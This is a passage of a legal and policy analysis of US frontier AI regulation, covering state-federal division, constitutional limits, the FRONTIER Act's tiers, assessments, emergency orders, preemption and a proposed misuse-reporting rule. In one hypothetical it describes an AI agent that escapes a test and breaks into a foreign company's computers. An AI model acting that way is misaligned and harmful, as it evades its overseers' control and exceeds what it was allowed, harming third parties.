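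The National Governors Association proposed a different division in November 2026. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that the association wants the federal government to oversee national and international risks and states to govern uses of AI in areas they already regulate. The Illinois frontier law regulates development and concerns national risks, so on one reading the proposal would leave its subject to federal oversight. But Townhall's *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026) reports that the governors also warned against federal overreach and will judge any attempt at preemption by their own principles of federalism.

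The argument barely supports the claim that states should stop regulating now. Frazier told the subcommittee that federal silence on a national issue cannot give states permission to act, and he cited Cooter and Siegel for the view that such issues belong to the federal government alone. But a theory of what Congress may do does not show that states must wait for Congress. Siegel does defend the dormant Commerce Clause, but a challenger would still have to show that a particular frontier law violates it. If Illinois repealed its law today, large developers would avoid the annual audits due to begin in 2028, and no federal statute would require audits in their place.

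## What federal law could add and what limits it

Congress could require audits of every frontier developer in the country under its power to regulate commerce among the states and with foreign nations. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Supreme Court explained that this power covers the channels of interstate commerce, the people and things moving through them, and activities that substantially affect interstate commerce. A frontier training run easily qualifies because the developer buys chips on a world market, recruits staff from many states and usually sells the finished model across state and national borders.

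A developer that used a model only inside its own offices probably could not show that its work was purely local. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court let Congress prohibit marijuana that Californians grew or received free for their own medical use, because such supplies could together affect the national market. A frontier model that writes its developer's software or helps train the company's next product affects a national market more directly.

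Congress has less freedom to regulate what users do. The Court struck down a federal ban on guns near schools in *Lopez* because possessing a gun is not an economic activity. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), it refused to apply the federal chemical weapons law to a woman who had spread irritant chemicals on a romantic rival's car and door, and left that kind of assault to the states. A federal law against every harmful use of a chatbot would raise the same problem, which Congress could avoid by limiting the law to planned mass-casualty attacks.

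Federal criminal law already covers much of the water-plant example. Tampering with a public water system is a federal crime, and so is breaking into computers used in interstate commerce. A new federal law would therefore add most by imposing duties on AI companies.

### Constitutional limits on those duties

Congress can regulate developers directly, but it cannot order state officials to enforce federal rules. A 1993 handgun law required local police chiefs and sheriffs to check buyers' backgrounds until a national system was ready. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held, five to four, that the federal government may not conscript state officers to run a federal programme. Congress therefore could not order Ohio's police to investigate every account that a developer reports, but it could pay Ohio to do so, or send Ohio the reports and let the state decide whether to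 investigate.

The Court applied the same principle to state legislatures in *Murphy v. NCAA* when it struck down a federal law that barred states from authorizing sports betting. For that reason, a federal ban on state AI laws is constitutionally doubtful on its own. It is much more likely to be upheld if it accompanies federal duties for developers, even if Congress words it as an instruction to the states.

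Disclosure duties must also satisfy the First Amendment. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government may require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services if the duty is reasonable and not too burdensome. The date of a safety incident fits that description, but a developer's opinion of how dangerous its model is may not. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and extremism, because the reports would force them to take positions on contested subjects.

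A developer could argue that catastrophic risk is a contested subject too. This argument seems weak against a duty to publish test results, since an outsider can check whether a model gives working instructions for a nerve agent. It is stronger against a requirement that the company publish its own judgement about how much risk is acceptable. A federal law would face the same objection as a state law.

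The Fourth Amendment matters most for misuse detection. It restricts searches by the government, so a developer that scans conversations on its own initiative normally does not violate it. That can change when the government requires or strongly encourages the scanning. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules required railways to test crews for drugs and alcohol after serious accidents, and allowed them to test after some other incidents. The Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment even to the optional tests, because the government had removed legal obstacles to them and made clear that it wanted to share the results. A law that gave developers immunity for scanning and asked for what they found could also bring their scanning under the Fourth Amendment.

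The Court upheld the warrantless railway tests because their purpose was safety, not prosecution. It was stricter in *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), where a public hospital tested pregnant patients for cocaine and gave positive results to the police. A federal duty to scan conversations would look more like the hospital's programme if it required reporting suspects, and more like the railways' if it only required cutting off dangerous users. In the second case, the police might never learn about those users.

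*United States v. Ackerman* (2016) concerns what the government may examine after a company reports a user. AOL's software recognized one of four images attached to an email as child abuse material. AOL sent the email to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, where an analyst opened all four images. The Tenth Circuit held that the center was a government entity or at least a government agent, and that opening the email and the unexamined images was a search. Staff at a national office for AI reports could probably read the passages that a developer's reviewer had already read, but they might need a warrant for the rest of the user's conversations.

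### What the president can do without a statute

Executive Order 14365, President Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws, directs federal officials and cannot displace a state law by itself. The Supremacy Clause gives priority over state law only to the Constitution, treaties, and federal laws made under the Constitution.

The order's Justice Department task force can sue, but a judge must still find that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or with existing federal law. In the department's best-known effort so far, the Colorado case, Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement for the state's law on May 14, 2026, before any court ruled. The lawsuit may have helped persuade Colorado's legislators to change the law.

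Withholding broadband money also pressures states to drop their AI laws, but a state that keeps its law loses only some funds, and the law remains in force. A state could argue that Congress created the $42.5 billion broadband programme to extend internet access and never authorized a condition about AI.

On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission voted two to zero to seek comment on a proposed policy statement. Broadband Breakfast reports that under the statement, a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". That is true of any state law, so the dispute is over whether a conflict exists. A policy statement only announces how an agency reads the law. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a Vermont musician sued a drug manufacturer after she was injected with its drug and lost her arm. The Food and Drug Administration had declared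 that its approval of drug labels preempted such claims, but the Supreme Court gave the declaration no weight.

A formal regulation would carry more weight, but the Federal Trade Commission's general authority covers unfair and deceptive practices. A federal rule against deceiving customers would hardly conflict with a state law requiring developers to publish accurate accounts of their safety tests.

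On September 29, 2026, the president and the heads of six technology companies also signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported. If a signatory falsely told the public that it had hired an auditor, the Federal Trade Commission might treat the claim as deceptive. But the accord cannot repeal a New York law, and it does not bind companies that did not sign it.

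The White House seemed to accept that it needed Congress. In March 2026 it published a legislative framework that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast.

### Who the FRONTIER Act would cover

The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on July 23, 2026. It has the same training threshold as the state laws but sorts developers by spending as well as revenue:

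| Tier | Test | Main duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trained, or began training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Report on each new model; incident reports |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in 36 months | Safety framework; annual compliance audit; registration; reports on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending in 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organization |

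The spending test would cover companies that the state laws mostly miss. A start-up that had spent $1.2 billion on training over three years and earned $60 million would be a large developer under the bill, but it would fall far below the $500 million in annual revenue that the three states require. The bill also allows fines against developers of any size, up to $1 million per violation for each day the violation continues.

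A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write the regulations. That official could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could extend the law to them.

Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it occurred. The bill's definition is usefully broader than the states' because it covers the theft of a model's weights and a loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. A developer would therefore probably have to file a federal report if its AI agent escaped a test and broke into a foreign company's computers. The bill does not define "loss of control", so developers would have some room to argue that an incident doesn't qualify.

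### Judging whether safeguards are good enough

The largest departure from state law is the independent assessment of very large developers. The auditors that Illinois requires mainly check whether a company follows its own plan. Federally licensed organizations would have access to unredacted records, judge whether the plan is adequate, and report at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response. The organization would then have seven days to judge that response, and the developer would have to send the organization's opinion to the government.

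An assessor would measure adequacy by whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model could meet this standard even if its developer skipped a worthwhile safeguard. Suppose a model brings $50 billion a year in benefits and carries a 1% yearly chance of a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion a year, so the model passes, even if a $100 million safeguard would halve the risk and save an average of $5 billion a year. A better test would be whether the developer had left out any precaution worth more than it cost.

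The bill also does not clearly require a developer to make the improvements its assessor recommends. It requires the developer to describe what it has done or intends to do, and penalizes material misstatements in its report to the government. The under secretary's regulations could make some corrections mandatory. Otherwise, a developer could publish a failing assessment and continue, unless the danger was imminent.

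Assessors would be immune from almost all lawsuits over disasters involving the models they assessed. An injured person would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and an assessor that followed the rules could not be guilty of it. Some protection is sensible, because few firms would assess frontier models if one mistake could bankrupt them. But the main penalty for careless work would then be the loss of a licence, and how well that deterred carelessness would depend on how closely the under secretary supervised assessors.

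### Emergency orders

An assessor that concluded a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. An order could cover the whole model or only certain users, purposes or means of access.

The process has two steps:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary judgement. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary can skip this if there is no time. The order lasts at most 45 days.
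2. The secretary makes a written finding and issues a final order, which lasts 90 days. Each renewal lasts up to 90 days and requires a new finding.

The secretary may have as little as five days to issue a final order after deciding a hearing request. A developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days to decide the request. If both use all their time, the decision comes on day 40. The provisional order expires on day 45, and the secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional order is in force. A secretary who misses the deadline cannot issue another provisional order unless the facts have materially changed.

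The developer would also have reason to complain, because no court could review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on claims that the law itself is unconstitutional. A company might therefore lose up to 45 days of sales before a judge considered the evidence. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

This section would also take power away from the president, because its procedure would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. The administration could not repeat its June 2026 export controls on two Anthropic models on that ground without going through the secretary's procedure. Developers would gain a hearing and a time limit, but these restrictions would depend on one cabinet officer's willingness to use the procedure.

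### Enforcement by state attorneys general

State attorneys general could ask to receive the incident reports and audit results, and those who did could sue developers for violating the federal duties. Because participation is voluntary, this arrangement avoids the problem in *Printz*.

It would also solve some of the states' legal problems. Texas could sue over a California developer's late report without showing that Texas had power to regulate the company's conduct in California, though the court would still need jurisdiction over the company. If Texas won a money judgment in federal court, it could register the judgment with a federal court in California, where the old rule that courts do not enforce other states' penal laws should not apply.

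But the U.S. attorney general could take over. A state must normally give notice before it sues, and a federal lawsuit over the same violation blocks or suspends the state's case. An administration that wanted to protect a developer could sue first and settle cheaply. State attorneys general could not issue or enforce emergency orders.

### From a moratorium to a floor

In 2025 Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large tax and spending bill. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, forced a vote on removing it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 on July 1, 2025. The moratorium would have blocked state laws and given developers no federal safety duties.

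In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan proposed the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that would have put a three-year freeze on state laws governing how companies build AI models. In return, large developers would have had to publish safety plans and submit to outside audits every six months. The draft also protected whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The freeze and the main federal duties would have expired together unless Congress renewed them.

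The June freeze extended well beyond catastrophic risk. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Trahan's office expected it to displace the frontier safety laws, a California law on disclosing training data, and parts of another California law on watermarking AI content. According to Broadband Breakfast, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the freeze in a June 16 letter, fearing that companies would use the clause in court against other state laws.

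| | 2025 moratorium | June 2026 draft | July 2026 bill | November 2026 outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State rules displaced | AI rules generally | Rules on how developers build models | New duties on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Weaker rules than the federal ones |
| Duration | Ten years | Three years, unless renewed | No end date | No bill text yet |
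| Federal safety duties in return | None | Yes, for three years | Yes | Yes |
| Could states keep stronger rules on the same subject? | No | No | No | Yes |

Section 9 of the July bill is narrower than the June freeze but permanent. It would stop states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" in the three areas in the table. States could still protect minors, regulate most uses of AI, and apply general laws that do not target AI developers, so negligence lawsuits would probably survive.

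California could argue that SB 53 is not a "new" obligation because it has been in force since January 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets, and the ban on enforcing laws, not just adopting them, supports that reading. But a judge would start with the text, which does not settle what a duty must be new in relation to.

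Section 9 also has no delayed start, so it would displace state rules as soon as the bill became law. Large developers would then have at least a year before they had to publish a federal framework or undergo a federal audit. Very large ones would have another year after the government licensed the first available assessor. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the bill, asked its sponsors not to displace state laws until the federal replacements were ready, according to Capitol Releases. Congress could do this by adding one sentence that delays Section 9 until then.

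The trade association CCIA estimates that preempting state law would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption and that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate is of little use in judging this bill, because most of the 131 state AI laws that CCIA counted as enacted in 2025 concern matters other than catastrophic risk, and section 9 would leave those laws in place.

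### How a floor would work

On November 19, 2026, Trahan released an outline that replaced section 9 with floor preemption. She had not published the bill text by November 29, so the details below may change.

Some state and federal rules would be easy to compare. If the federal deadline for incident reports is 72 hours, California's 15-day deadline is weaker and would be preempted. A state that required reports within 48 hours could keep its rule. New York's 72-hour deadline matches the federal one, so a clause that preserves only "more protective" laws might not preserve it.

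Other comparisons would be harder. SB 53 has a slower deadline than the federal bill, but it protects employees who report dangers, and the bill's July text does not. If judges compared whole laws, California might lose its whistleblower rule because of its slower deadline. If they compared one provision at a time, developers would have to follow the strictest rule from each state. Comparing single provisions fits the idea of a floor better but gives companies less of the uniformity they want.

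People may also disagree about whom a rule protects. Suppose Illinois required developers to keep all conversations for five years so that police could search them after an attack. The rule might protect potential victims but expose everyone else's private conversations. Congress would need to say what kind of protection counts and who decides; otherwise, judges would decide case by case.

A federal floor would not automatically protect stronger state laws from other challenges. A developer could still argue under *Pike* that a state's law burdened interstate commerce too much. The Supreme Court has required Congress to be unmistakably clear when it frees states from this commerce limit, and a promise not to preempt their laws may not be clear enough. Congress could expressly authorize the stronger laws as well.

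### Prospects in the next Congress

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the bill, which went to two House committees in July. In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan may proceed without Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes. Her version would expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build new models. If the House and Senate do not pass H.R. 9925 before this Congress ends in January 2027, it will expire and have to be reintroduced.

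Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November 2026, which favours a federal floor. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership, is drafting his own frontier bill with a floor and would reject one that made federal standards a ceiling. But Democrats are four votes short of the 60 needed to end debate on most Senate bills. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, which is 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate than Democrats have.

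Public opinion may help a federal law pass. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a survey in which 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. That result does not settle whether federal law should preempt state law. Crowell & Moring expect bipartisan openings but call the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government.

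Lieu also wants Congress to pass his separate AI Kill Switch Act before January. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order the most powerful systems slowed or shut down after certain incidents. Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but the bill might not have covered that breach. It excludes incidents during structured testing and systems not offered to others, and the breach began in a test and involved an unreleased model.

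### The water-plant attack under the bill

If the July version of the FRONTIER Act had been in force when the man in Ohio opened his account in California, it would not have required the developer to monitor him or to report him when he asked about weaknesses in water-treatment software. The Act contains no duty to report suspicious users, and its 24-hour deadline for telling the police applies only after a critical safety incident.

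Regulations might fill part of the gap. The under secretary would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and could perhaps require each one to explain how the company looks for planned attacks. An auditor would then check whether the company did what it had promised, but the company still would not have to report planned attacks to the police.

After the attack, the bill would do more than state law. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes help with a "cyber weapon" that is not publicly available, even when a person directs the attack. If the model's advice counted as such help and contributed materially to the sixty injuries, the developer would have 72 hours to report the incident. If the developer knew that the attackers might strike again, it would have to tell the police within 24 hours. The Texas attorney general could receive the federal report and sue if the report was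 late.

The secretary could also order the developer to restrict answers about water-plant software for some or all users while investigators looked for the accomplice. The order would not help with copies of a model that people had already downloaded, unless someone who knew of the order was working with the developer.

The bill would be harder to enforce against the foreign developer. It covers the developer if the company does business in American or foreign commerce and its model passes the computing threshold. But the bill does not require foreign companies to appoint an American representative, nor does it treat sales to Americans as consent to a court's jurisdiction. Suing the company and collecting a fine would therefore be as uncertain as under *Fuld* alone. The bill also adds no new way to find or extradite the accomplice.

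### What a misuse-reporting law would need

The July bill might even prevent a state from filling the gap. Section 9 covers state duties to report "safety or security incidents involving an AI model". A developer could argue that this phrase includes a law on reporting dangerous users. The state would reply that it was regulating the use of AI, which section 9 generally allows. If Congress does not want to write its own rule on suspicious users, it should at least say clearly that states may write theirs.

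A federal reporting rule would first need to specify when a developer must report a user. Suppose a service has 500 million users, 50 of whom are planning a serious attack. Its software flags 45 of them and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 other users. If the developer had to forward every flag, the authorities would receive about 50,000 reports, fewer than one in 1,000 of them about a real attacker. Suppose human reviewers then discard 99% of the false alarms and, by mistake, nine of the real cases. The authorities would receive about 536 reports, roughly one in 15 of them about a real attacker. These figures are invented, but police could use the reports more easily if the duty to report began after human review. The drawback is that reviewers could mistakenly discard reports about real attackers, as they did with nine in this example.

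Defining what triggers a report will be difficult. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, a reportable incident still had no settled definition. It would be better to start with a narrow rule that requires a developer to report when a trained reviewer concludes that a user is seriously planning to kill or injure people, whether or not the user has named a date. The reviewer should not need proof that the attack is imminent, the standard OpenAI applied when it decided not to report the Tumbler Ridge shooter.

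The law would also need several other parts:

- A single national office should receive reports at any hour and pass them to the right state or foreign police. Congress would have to pay for enough staff to read them, and *Printz* means that it could invite state police to follow up but not order them to.
- Congress should amend the Stored Communications Act to permit these disclosures, including the relevant conversation, without having to call every case an emergency. A separate exception could let developers warn one another about a confirmed threat.
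- The duty should apply to what a developer already knows. A general order to scan would invite a Fourth Amendment challenge and might put prosecutions at risk.
- Developers should have immunity for careful reports made in good faith, and penalties only for knowingly failing to report. Otherwise they would have reason to report almost everyone.
- The office should delete mistaken reports after a fixed period and publish how many reports led to an investigation.

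A company can avoid a duty based on knowledge by not looking for misuse. The banking rules prevent this by requiring banks to monitor transactions, but the Supreme Court has held that customers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in ordinary bank records. After *Chatrie*, Congress cannot safely assume the same about chatbot conversations. It could instead require every large developer to publish whether it looks for planned attacks, how many accounts its staff review and how many they report, so a company that stopped looking would have to disclose that.

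Congress would also have to decide how small a company the reporting duty should cover. The FRONTIER Act's tiers depend on who trained the model, but the first person to notice an attacker may work for a small software firm that runs someone else's model and has the customer's name. The duty should probably fall on whoever reviews the conversation and knows of the danger.
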